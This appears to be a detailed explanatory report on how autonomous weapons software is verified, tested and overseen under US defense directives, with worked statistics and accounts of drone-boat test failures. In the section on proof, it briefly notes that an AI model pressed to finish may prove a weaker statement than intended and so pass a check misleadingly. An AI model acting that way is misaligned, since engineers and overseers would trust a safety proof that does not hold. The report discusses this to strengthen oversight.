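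NASA defines regression testing as systematically retesting software after a change to make sure the change has not introduced defects or broken something that used to work. Engineers keep a library of tests with known correct results and rerun it after each update. NASA's requirement on regression testing, *SWE-191*, calls for the retest to include all safety-critical code.

Suppose the library contains a test that moves a simulated weapon across the boundary and checks that it aborts. The faulty update passes because the weapon does abort. The test would have to run for a few more seconds to show the weapon going on to attack. More systematically, testers could try to force each of the 20 possible moves between different states and compare the results with the stored matrix. That would reveal the new 1, provided they tried that move within five seconds. Regression tests are easy to repeat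 and run on the real software, but they only cover situations somebody thought of.

Model checking covers every situation in a simplified description of the software. The description here might track the five states and four yes-or-no facts: whether the weapon is activated, whether it is inside the boundary, whether it has a satellite signal and whether the five seconds are still running. That makes 5 × 2⁴ = 80 combinations. Starting from the safe state, the model checker adds every combination the software could reach in one step, then in two, and continues until it finds no new ones. If any step enters the engage state while the weapon is outside the boundary or deactivated, the program prints the sequence of steps that led there, so the engineers don't have to think of that sequence themselves.

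The number of combinations doubles with each further yes-or-no fact, so 20 more would turn 80 into about 84 million. Modern model checkers can represent far more combinations than that compactly, but engineers still have to simplify, for example by reducing exact coordinates to "inside" or "outside". The result holds for the simplified model, so the checker will not detect an error in the code that computes "inside".

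### The duty to retest in 2012 and 2023

The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's directive required a regression test of the software after any change that followed initial operational testing. The test had to confirm that critical safety features had not degraded and identify new operating states and changes in the state transition matrix. Each new or revised state then needed its own testing. If the matrix had changed, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic testing across the department, could order a new operational test of the whole weapon.

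The 2023 edition no longer names regression testing. Programs must test changed software with "best-available DoD means and methods", using automated tools such as modeling and simulation whenever feasible. The testing must still identify new operating states, but it must now also identify "other relevant changes", where the 2012 edition specified changes in the matrix. The update described above adds only a new route between existing states. Testing had to identify that route under the 2012 edition, but under the 2023 edition it has to do so only if somebody judges the route relevant. A changed matrix can still lead to a whole-system test, but the director can order one only if somebody has noticed the change.

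Whether the new wording is stricter depends on the tools available. Rerunning old tests may no longer be enough if the department has a model checker that suits the weapon, but "best-available" sets no minimum if the department has nothing better than a limited set of tests. The 2023 text also gives the director more discretion. Additional testing of a new state was automatic in 2012, but it is now "appropriate and tailored" and subject to the director's instructions.

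It makes sense to move away from a rule built around states, because engineers who retrain the software that recognizes targets may change what the weapon attacks without adding a state or a transition. Both editions cover retraining under their general duty to retest changes, but the specific trigger based on states doesn't cover it. Retraining will also be frequent if the department gets the adaptable software it wants, because the 2023 edition requires tests to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data".

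### Code review, proof and trusted monitors

In code review, someone other than the programmer reads the change before it goes in. A good reviewer can ask why the weapon should resume at all, which no automated tool will do. But people are poor at tracing interactions between parts of a program by reading. The resume update might be five sensible-looking lines, and the other reasons for aborting might be in files that the reviewer never opens.

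Proof covers more than model checking because it can handle the actual code and any coordinates. Engineers state a property that should always hold, such as "whenever the weapon enters engage, it is activated and inside the boundary". They show that the property holds at the start and that none of the eight transitions can break it, so it holds after any number of steps. A program called a proof checker confirms each line of the argument. The update adds a ninth transition that breaks the property, so the proof fails.

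Proofs of this kind used to take a great deal of work. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs may do), whose developers completed a machine-checked proof of its C code in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C. The proof had about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including tool development, or roughly half a working day for each line of code. The kernel later ran on an uncrewed Boeing helicopter in a Pentagon research program. Professional hackers who were given control of one part of the helicopter's mission computer could not get into the rest.

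AI models can now write long machine-checked proofs with little human help. Nobody has to trust the model, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. A team that once spent months repairing a proof after each software change can now have a model attempt the repair, and treat a failed repair as a warning that the change may be faulty.

Models reduce the work of writing the proof, but people still have to decide what to prove. A model could prove that the valley weapon never attacks from outside the boundary, and the weapon would still hit the radar across the road. Someone also has to read the statement that was proved, because a model required to finish may prove a weaker statement than the one intended. The proof also assumes that the processor and sensors work correctly and that the satellite signal is genuine.

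Where a component, such as an image recognizer, is too complex for proof, engineers can apply proof to the runtime monitor that checks its actions. In the valley weapon, the monitor would check activation, position and time before allowing the move to engage. The engineers then need to prove only three things:

- The monitor evaluates its conditions correctly.
- The weapon cannot bypass it.
- The fallback, here abort, is safe to enter from any state.

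The need to isolate the monitor from the recognizer is easy to overlook, but if they share memory, a fault in one can overwrite the other. The Department of Defense guidebook treats isolating critical code from noncritical code as a separate method, alongside formal verification and "runtime assurance", its term for this kind of monitoring.

A monitor can check only conditions it can measure. It can compare coordinates and count seconds, but to check that the object ahead is an enemy radar truck, it would need its own recognizer, which would have the same problems as the weapon's.

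### Why an image recognizer has no full specification

To build a learned recognizer, engineers collect labeled images instead of writing rules for it to apply. They then run a training program that adjusts millions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the network's answers mostly agree with the labels. A reviewer can read the code that runs the network, and engineers can prove that the code multiplies the numbers correctly, but neither check establishes whether the network recognizes enemy vehicles.

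The obstacle to verifying the recognizer is that someone would have to specify which arrangements of pixels show an enemy vehicle and which don't, for every angle, distance, season, kind of damage and camouflage. If anyone could do that, the weapon would not need a learned recognizer. The image also lacks some of the information needed to tell whether a vehicle is an enemy's. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed T-72 tanks, and a captured tank keeps the same shape when it changes sides.

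The 2023 edition of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 reflects this divide. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. It also calls for rigorous testing to show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", but does not specify those requirements. In practice, developers use labeled test images in place of a specification, so the evidence is statistical and shows how often the recognizer is right in trials. The department's guidebook warns that the performance of black-box components is unknown in untested scenarios.

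### What neural-network verification can prove

Researchers can prove narrower properties of a trained network. Most methods calculate limits on the output for a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose a toy network has an input *x* between −1 and 1. One neuron computes *a* = max(0, *x*), another computes *b* = max(0, −*x*), and the output is *y* = *a* + *b*. To prove that *y* never exceeds 1, a method might first add the two neurons' limits, but each can reach 1, so this gives a limit of 2 and the proof fails. Splitting the input range at zero solves the problem, because in each half one neuron is 0 and the other is at most 1. Real tools split repeatedly, and in the worst case the number of pieces doubles with every neuron, which makes large networks hard to verify.

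Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, compared seven such tools in July 2025 on a wide range of problems. The table shows some of the networks and the properties the tools tried to prove.

| Network | Size | Property |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Ten rules linking the positions and speeds of two aircraft to the advice |
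| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | The label stays correct if no color value changes by more than 1/255 of its range |
| Indoor object recognizers | 466,000 to 7.4 million parameters | The label stays correct for tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 millimeters |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | The label stays correct under small changes to the pixels |
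| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million parameters | The label stays correct under changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |
| A cut-down YOLO object detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still marks the right object after small changes |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to another 1,082. Those totals cover the collision-avoidance networks, the indoor recognizers and the 100-class classifiers, but not the other three rows, which were in a separate track. Most problems had a time limit of a few minutes or less.

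The collision-avoidance network is the most encouraging case for weapons, though it is tiny. Its inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, so people can write rules about what it should do. One rule is that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of that rule covers every such encounter within the stated input ranges.

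The image properties are much weaker. Each shows only that the answer for one particular picture stays the same when that picture changes slightly. A drone's camera moves far more than 0.01 millimeters between frames, and a proof about one picture does not apply to the next. The two vision transformers also misclassified about four in ten ordinary test images.

Some researchers work around the missing specification by using a second network to generate images. In one competition problem, an aircraft used a camera to steer along a taxiway. A generator produced the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that varied the surroundings. The tools could then check the steering over a range of positions instead of around a single photograph. A weapons developer could try the same with a generator that produces images of a tank from any angle. The proof would cover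 only images the generator can produce, so it would not cover a kind of camouflage absent from the generator's training data.

The tools also make mistakes. After allowing for small rounding differences, Kaulen and colleagues counted 437 wrong or unsupported answers from one tool, which samples inputs instead of covering the whole range. Four others had between 2 and 20, and the winner had none. The organizers also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another because of rounding. A proof for a weapon's recognizer would therefore have to account for the arithmetic of the weapon's chip.

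These tools improve every year, so the 2025 results are best read as a minimum for what they can do in 2026. Even with larger networks and longer time limits, the tools would still have no definition of an enemy vehicle to check against.

### How much checking under MIL-STD-882E

Because nobody can apply every method to every line of code, MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, helps development programs decide where to concentrate their effort. The 2023 edition of the Department of Defense directive requires designers to follow this standard, which the 2012 edition did not mention. NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016) covers the same subject for the alliance.

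Under the standard, engineers combine two judgments instead of estimating how likely the software is to fail, because a single software function has no useful failure history. The first is how bad the resulting accident could be, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic, where catastrophic includes any death. The second is how much control the software has, in five categories. The top category is for software that controls dangerous hardware when nothing else can detect a fault and step in, and the bottom category is for software that has no effect on safety.

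If the valley weapon has no radio link and no separate monitor, its boundary check is in the top category. Because a failure of the check could also kill someone, it is at the highest of five levels of criticality. The program must then analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety-specific testing. At the next level down it can skip analyzing the code, and at the lowest it needs no safety-specific work.

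An independent monitor reduces the software's unchecked control, but the standard's requirements for deadly hazards change little. The boundary check stays at the highest level even when a single independent safeguard has time to intervene. It drops one level only if another part of the system must complete the command and each hazard has redundant, independent protections.

The same ranking guides retesting. LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, writes that safety criticality, not budget or schedule, should determine the amount of regression testing. Under the standard, however, if a program leaves out the work required at the highest level, it must record the risk as high, and the program manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

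The standard measures the effort put into verification, which is most effective on software that people can analyze. An engineer can review the boundary check line by line, but reviewing a recognizer's weights would not convince anyone that it works, even though a wrong identification is just as deadly as a wrong position.

### The September 2026 rules on AI-written code

AI now writes much new software, so a programmer might ask a model for both the resume update and the tests that go with it. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8, sets rules for this. Its main requirements are:

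- A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical or security-critical functions.
- Teams must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and put it through the same or similar review and security testing as code written by hand. This includes AI-generated tests.
- Before adding the code, reviewers must look for safety implications, logical errors and subtle bugs, among other things.
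- Teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software.

Developers remain fully accountable for the result. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, thought this suggests that personnel could be in trouble if things go badly.

Including AI-generated tests was wise, because the same error about the purpose of abort may lead a model to produce both an update that resumes too readily and a test that stops as soon as the weapon aborts. The test then passes, and the person approving the change sees no failure. Whether human approval would catch the fault depends on the reviewer's time and skill, and the rules on AI-written code do not require a reviewer from outside the team. They also do not require model checking or proof, which would find this particular fault without relying on anyone's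 attention.

The instruction's wording covers weapons. It applies to all of the department's software, mentions embedded systems and includes firmware, the software built into a device. It excludes software funded from the department's budgets for research and early prototypes, but only until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. The software in a prototype drone would therefore come under the rules when the drone was sent to a combat unit. The instruction does not make clear whether someone must then review the AI-written code already in the drone. Offices can also request exceptions.

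Its list of references includes neither Directive 3000.09 nor MIL-STD-882E, so a weapons program has to combine the documents itself. The Department of War instruction favors frequent releases and tells testers to accept validated automated results as evidence. But under the directive, any release that changes the state transition matrix may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. A team that releases software every week could hardly carry out that test each time.

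## Testing the weapon before and after it is fielded

Nobody can fully specify what a learned recognizer should do, so people have to test it to find out how reliable it is. The valley weapon's trials start with a radio receiver on a laboratory bench and should continue as long as units use the weapon.

### Who runs the tests and who judges them

The manufacturer and the military service buying the weapon run developmental testing. Engineers first play recorded radar pulses into the receiver on a test bench. They then fly the aircraft with a dummy warhead toward a transmitter on a test range and change one condition at a time, such as the transmitter's power or the strength of the jamming. They expect failures and use them to correct the design. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, the under secretary for research and engineering evaluates this work and oversees the setting of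 "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The directive gives no figures for these thresholds.

In operational testing, soldiers operate the weapon instead of engineers. They plan missions using the manuals they would have in war, against a mock enemy who hides, moves and jams signals. Some faults appear only at this stage because the engineers had learned to work around them. For example, an engineer might always give the navigation system a minute to settle before launch, which a soldier in a hurry would not do. Each service has its own organization for these tests, separate from the office buying the weapon. The Army's is the Army Test and Evaluation Command.

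Those organizations still belong to a service that wants the weapon. In 1983 Congress created an independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). According to POGO, a Washington watchdog group, the director's office assesses whether weapons are ready for combat before they are mass-produced and reports its findings to Congress and the public.

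Under the directive, the director oversees the standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons, including what data testers must collect. The director also approves the operational test plans for the largest programs and others on the office's oversight list, and evaluates whether the weapons on that list have met the standards. A weapon not on the list must go through the same kinds of testing, but the military service judges the results itself.

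### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the valley weapon flies 20 realistic missions and never attacks the wrong object. A weapon that makes that mistake on one mission in ten would still have a 12% chance of completing all 20 without error, so the result is weak evidence against an error rate as high as 10%.

To find out what a clean record does rule out, testers can run the earlier search-area formula in reverse, with *p* as the chance of failure in each trial and *n* as the number of independent trials. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes the chance of no failures exactly 5%:

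(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 20 missions this gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%. To support a claim that the weapon fails less than once in 100 trials, testers need at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1 trials, which means 299. For less than once in 1,000 they need 2,995. Any failure along the way raises the number:

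| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Few programs could afford thousands of live flights. A loitering munition also destroys itself when it attacks, so testers who want to reuse it have to break off the dive, which leaves the last seconds untested. Even a rate of one wrongful attack per 1,000 missions may be too high, because armed forces that fly 10,000 missions should then expect about ten.

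The 95% figure means that a weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 would complete 299 trials without a failure slightly less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular weapon has a failure rate below 1 in 100 also depends on how likely the design was to be good before testing, so it need not be 95%.

Repeating the test until the weapon passes can also invalidate the calculation. Suppose engineers stop at each failure, make a repair that doesn't help, and start a new run of 299 trials. If the weapon's true failure rate stays at 1%, it has about a 40% chance of producing at least one clean run in ten attempts. A test report should therefore state how many runs the engineers started, as well as the result of the last one.

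Testers also have to decide what counts as a trial. Decisions made on the same flight share weather, sensor settings and perhaps a fault, so they may not be independent. Suppose the weapon makes 15 flights, passes 20 civilian transmitters on each, and decides correctly every time. If all 300 decisions are independent, they support an error rate below 1 in 100 per transmitter. If the weapon tends to get all the decisions on a flight right or all of them wrong, testers effectively have only 15 trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is 18%.

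### When conditions differ from the tests

The bound applies only to missions with the same mix of conditions as the trials. Suppose all 299 successes came in clear weather, while one real mission in ten takes place in snow. The trials put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate in clear weather, but the failure rate in snow is untested and could be 100%. The bound for all missions is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11%.

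New terrain has the same effect. On a flat test range, radar pulses reach the receiver directly. In a steep valley they also bounce off the cliffs, so the weapon may place the transmitter on the wrong hillside. Extra flights over the flat range would tighten the bound for flat ground but would not reveal this problem.

An enemy is harder to allow for than snow or cliffs because it searches for the weapon's weak points. Suppose one arrangement of decoys in every thousand would fool the valley weapon. A test of 299 trials with random arrangements has a 74% chance of missing it. An enemy that discovers the arrangement can use it every time, raising the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 100%.

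The directive therefore requires testing against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers can appoint a red team, a group that tries to defeat the weapon with equipment an enemy could plausibly have. If the red team fails, testers learn something useful, but they cannot calculate the weapon's failure rate from the result. How much they learn depends on the red team's skill, the time it had and whether it could study the weapon's software.

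Software updates cause a different problem, because the earlier trials tested an earlier version of the weapon. Strictly, the count returns to zero with each release. Nobody can fly 299 missions for every release, so engineers argue that a change could not have affected most of the old results, and they support this with regression tests. The argument is good for a boundary check in an isolated block of code, but much weaker for a retrained recognizer, because retraining can alter every weight in the network.

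The directive helps keep the statistics relevant by requiring combatant commanders to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design and testing. A commander should not, for example, send a weapon tested only over open desert into a town. Commanders therefore need to know what the tests covered. They do not have the same control over what the enemy does after launch.

### What simulation can add

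Engineers can simulate a million missions in the time it takes to arrange a few live ones. If none of them fails, the 3/*n* formula limits the simulated weapon's failure rate to 3 in a million. The real weapon can still fail because of anything the simulation leaves out, so the limit on its failure rate has two parts:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of real failures that the simulation misses

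Only live trials can measure the second part. If engineers fly 60 of the simulated missions for real and find no failure that the simulation missed, the bounds on that part and on the whole are both about 5%. The 60 flights would have supported almost the same figure without any simulation.

Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for proving that there are none. A program can search millions of combinations of terrain, jamming and decoys to find the ones in which the simulated weapon performs worst, and testers can then use their few live flights to try those combinations. A failure found this way is worth investigating even if the simulation is imperfect, because a live flight can confirm it.

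Engineers can also justify more trust in a simulation by comparing measurements instead of passes and failures. One live flight produces thousands of readings, such as the strength of the radar signal at each moment. To validate a simulation of the valley weapon's receiver, they could proceed as follows:

1. They state what the simulation is for, such as predicting the distance at which the receiver detects a certain radar, and how large an error they will accept.
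2. They write down its predictions for a range of conditions, including extreme ones, before flying.
3. They fly those missions and compare the results, leaving out any flight whose data they used to build the simulation.
4. They repeat the comparison when the weapon or the enemy's equipment changes.

An official then decides whether to accept the simulation for that purpose, a step the Pentagon calls accreditation. The purpose matters because a simulation can be accurate about one thing and poor at another. Physicists understand radio waves well, so engineers can predict signal strength with some confidence. Computer-generated pictures of tanks are riskier, because image-recognition software may depend on small details found only in real photographs. A simulated enemy can use only the tactics that its programmers wrote or their search methods found.

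In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave the department 13 recommendations on testing policy. They include repeated testing during development with digital twins, which are virtual copies of a system that engineers update with data from the real one. The department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 12, 2026 it had not addressed any of them, according to the Office of Senator Warren.

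### Emergent behavior, fast reprogramming and new operating states

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". This behavior comes from interactions between parts of a system or between systems, so engineers may find nothing wrong when they test each one alone.

Suppose each valley weapon attacks only when its estimated probability that a target is an enemy radar reaches 90%, and raises that estimate when another weapon reports the same thing. Weapon A gets a poor sensor reading of a transmitter, estimates 60% and reports it. Weapon B, whose estimate is also low, treats the report as confirmation, raises its own estimate and reports back. A then counts B's report as new evidence. After a few exchanges both estimates pass 90%, although neither weapon has had a clear reading.

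Testing a single weapon could not reveal faults that arise when weapons interact. Ten weapons form 45 pairs, and some effects appear only when three or more interact, so testers have to try groups of the size that units will use. They can't list every unexpected behavior in advance, but they can vary the conditions widely, record every message between the weapons, and look for attacks that the recorded evidence does not justify. Simulation suits this work because the faults lie in the software's logic, which a computer can run exactly as the weapon does.

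For weapons that go to senior review, the directive adds that officials must verify before fielding that tests have shown engineers can reprogram the weapons fast enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors". It sets no limit in hours or days. A sensible test would give the engineers recordings of an unfamiliar civilian radar that the weapon mistakes for an enemy's, and time them until every weapon in a unit has a corrected library.

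It also leaves open whether the time must include retesting. If engineers produce a correction in six hours and testers need three weeks to check it, commanders have to choose between a weapon with a known fault and one with an untested correction. Fast reprogramming therefore gives much less protection without equally fast testing.

When a weapon is given a new operating state, the directive's extra testing has to "characterize" how the weapon behaves in that state. Suppose engineers let the valley weapon land on a hillside and wait for a radar to switch on. The earlier flights don't show how it behaves on the ground. Testers would need to learn whether the mission clock keeps running, whether the weapon still calculates its position correctly after a day in the cold, and what happens if a shepherd picks it up. They would also have to test the transitions into and out of the new state, such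 as taking off with a low battery.

### The drone-boat trials of 2025

Some of the best-documented recent failures happened at sea. In July 2025 the US Navy held a test near the California coast to showcase its leading autonomous drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash, reported that two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats.

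A few weeks earlier, in a separate test, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error together caused both accidents. Communication broke down between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. This explanation rests on one unnamed source, and the Navy and both boat builders declined to comment. Two other people said the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, a supplier of autonomy software for some of the boats.

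The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) describes a third case, a May 2025 exercise with boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. More than a dozen boats failed to follow their instructions and automatically went idle, according to The Daily Upside's summary, *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Crews spent the night towing them to shore and finished at nine the next morning. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software's configuration, according to an excerpt from the Journal's article in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

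These accounts all concern simpler tasks than choosing or attacking a target, such as moving, stopping and following instructions, so they provide little evidence of how often an autonomous weapon would pick the wrong target. They are better evidence about the connections between systems. The July collision involved boats from two makers and was reportedly caused by a communication problem between separately built software. Going idle after a fault may be safe in open water, but a boat that stops in front of another drone boat is an obstacle.

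Trials are held partly to expose failures, and Anduril answered the reports with a blog post admitting that it fails a lot. But testers need to find faults early enough to correct them cheaply. When Reuters reported the accidents, the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, and the company was already building dozens of boats a month, so any correction would have to include boats already built.

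The reports also give no failure rate, because they count accidents but not trials. The Daily Upside mentions two crashes of Anduril's Altius drones during Air Force tests in November 2025. If the flights were independent and resembled real missions, two crashes in 61 flights would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10, and it would take 628 flights with two crashes to support a claim of below 1 in 100.

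### Monitoring after fielding

Once units have the weapon, the service that owns it must monitor whether changes in its design or surroundings call for more testing. The service does this with the under secretary for research and engineering and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who also sets standards for the data that programs collect after fielding. For weapons that go to senior review, officials must verify before fielding that a system is in place to monitor changes in the operational environment, the data the weapon receives and the way units use it.

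The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use through any acquisition route, including prototype programs, so it is hard to avoid these duties by calling a weapon a prototype. The definition excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

For the valley weapon, analysts could start monitoring by comparing the radar pulses that weapons receive on missions with those in the test recordings. If a new kind of civilian weather radar starts to appear, they can warn units and order new tests before a weapon attacks one. This check works even when nobody knows whether past attacks were correct, which is often the case. A munition without a radio link loses its records when it explodes, so someone has to inspect the wreckage from the air or on the ground to learn what it hit.

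Fielded weapons may also be too few, or their failures too rare, for a record of use to show how reliable they are. If a weapon attacks the wrong object once in 1,000 missions, there is only a 39% chance of at least one such attack in 500 missions. Near misses are more common and so give earlier warning. In its June 2026 draft of the defense bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a repository for data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. The repository would be most useful if the services also recorded how many missions they had flown.

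### Cuts to the test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an immediate reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. He described some of the office's work as redundant, nonessential and not required by law, and argued that the office slowed delivery of the best systems to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. Former senior defense officials told the magazine that the cuts might speed up fielding but could remove critical independent oversight.

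The order left the office with 30 authorized civilian posts, but accounts differ on how many it had before. The Office of Senator Warren cites GAO for a starting figure of 126, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a loss of nearly 100 posts. But the table of posts by team in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 for May 2025. It also shows a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026, which the senator's letter leaves out. The naval warfare team went from 15 posts to 6 and then back to 8, and the land warfare team went from 19 to 4 and then to 5.

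The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, the remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, unfamiliar fields, or both. When work stopped on a support contract, they lost ready access to test data for about two months. They warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. This is a prediction, and the loss of most of the office's staff may have influenced it, but they are best placed to know what they no longer have time to check. GAO concluded that the reorganization had reduced the office's capacity for oversight but had streamlined some processes.

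Autonomous weapons are especially at risk of inadequate testing if they arrive through fast acquisition routes, such as the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the traditional steps. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the test office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of such programs, but that its list included only 15 of about 110 of them in February 2026. Some of the office's staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

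The 2023 directive requires developmental and operational testing of autonomous weapons, whatever the acquisition route. But it relies on the director to approve test plans, judge results and order tests of new operating states. If nobody in the office has time to follow a drone program, the service must still test the weapon, but the outside check on its work largely disappears.

For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the department argues cuts to the office will save money. The previous year's defense act required the Secretary of Defense to request enough money to carry out the director's legal duties, so the proposal is hard to defend unless a much smaller office can still do the work. By May 2026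 the department had not given Congress an analysis to support the reorganization, according to Warren's office.

The public can also see less of the office's work. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to its annual reports for the past 25 years. The department called the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". POGO found on August 17 that anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files on the department's website, and it published copies. The law requires an unclassified version of each report. Without these reports, outsiders would have to rely largely on leaks and journalism to learn how a weapon performed in its operational tests, as they did with the drone boats.

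### Senator Gallego's letter and the 2027 defense bill

The order of June 5, 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days raised the question of whether the department would shorten testing. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, asked Hegseth in a letter what would reduce the risks if a revision "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". He warned that an enemy could deliberately trigger accidents with hastily fielded weapons, for example to make an ally withdraw permission for US bases. Testing only for accidental failures would miss this danger.

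Gallego's six numbered questions cover friendly fire, manipulation by adversaries, harm to civilians and briefings for allies. He does not ask in them how many trials a weapon must pass or who would judge the results, so the department could answer all six without committing to any amount of testing. He asked for a reply by June 26, but the department does not appear to have published one. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

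The Senate committee's draft of the defense bill would have written testing criteria for autonomous weapons into law. It would also have made the test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, adding to the office's work while its budget was falling.

The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. Three of its sections deal with testing in ways that would affect autonomous weapons along with others:

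- Section 212 concerns the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The 2025 reorganization had eliminated the senior civilian deputy posts, which had helped the office deal with military leaders on more equal terms.
- Section 217 concerns a repository for test and evaluation and regional test hubs, under the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center. GAO had asked whether the department needed its own store of digital test data, after the contract stoppage cut staff off from the one that a contractor managed.
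- Section 218 revises an existing requirement for an alternative testing pathway for designated programs.

The traditional sequence of one long developmental phase and one large operational test suits a weapon that stays the same, so an alternative pathway could help with software that changes every week. Programs could also use it to avoid the director's oversight. Its effect depends largely on whether programs that use it must still report how many trials they ran, under what conditions and with which version of the software.

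## Training, doctrine and procedures for using the weapon

Tests show how a weapon behaved in certain conditions, and procedures should keep units within those conditions. For the valley weapon, the procedures might fit on a card that the launch crew carries. The card below is an invented example, but any unit would need some version of each rule:

- The crew may launch only over open or mountainous country, which is all the trials covered, and never within 20 kilometers of an airport.
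- An intelligence officer must have checked the search area for friendly and civilian transmitters within the past two hours.
- Only the battalion commander or a named deputy may order the crew to activate the weapon.
- The crew must recall the weapon if friendly troops enter the area or the intelligence proves wrong. If jamming could block the recall, the crew may launch only when no friendly troops are due in the area before the weapon's time runs out.

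Engineers could also build the airport rule into the software as a boundary, but not the intelligence rule, because the weapon cannot detect whether anyone checked.

### A homing missile that locks on after launch

The Department of Defense directive relies on procedures most explicitly in its treatment of homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch. For example, a patrol aircraft might report an enemy missile boat beyond the horizon, and an operator on a ship might select that boat and enter its position. The missile flies there with its seeker off. Near the end, it switches the seeker on, searches a patch of sea that the directive calls the "acquisition basket", and homes in on whatever matches its target profile. The directive classifies the missile as semi-autonomous if it relies on procedures to "maximize the probability" that the basket contains only targets the operator selected.

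Those procedures would cover how old the sighting may be, when the seeker switches on, how much sea it searches and how close other ships may be. The age of the sighting matters most if the boat is moving. Suppose it can travel at 30 kilometers an hour, and that vessels the seeker would confuse with it are scattered at random, one for every 500 square kilometers. After *t* hours the boat could be anywhere within *R* = 30*t* kilometers of its last known position. To be sure of finding it, the seeker has to search the whole circle, and the chance that the circle contains no lookalike is:

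P = e^(−π*R*²/500)

| Age of the sighting | Radius to search | Area | Chance that only the selected boat is in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 3 km | 28 km² | 95% |
| 20 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 53% |
| 1 hour | 30 km | 2,827 km² | Less than 1% |

Searching a smaller area does not solve the problem; the unit needs a more recent sighting or fewer vessels nearby. If the sighting is 20 minutes old and the seeker searches only the inner 3 kilometers, there is about a 9% chance that the boat is in that area (assuming it is equally likely to be anywhere in the larger circle) and a 5% chance that a lookalike is.

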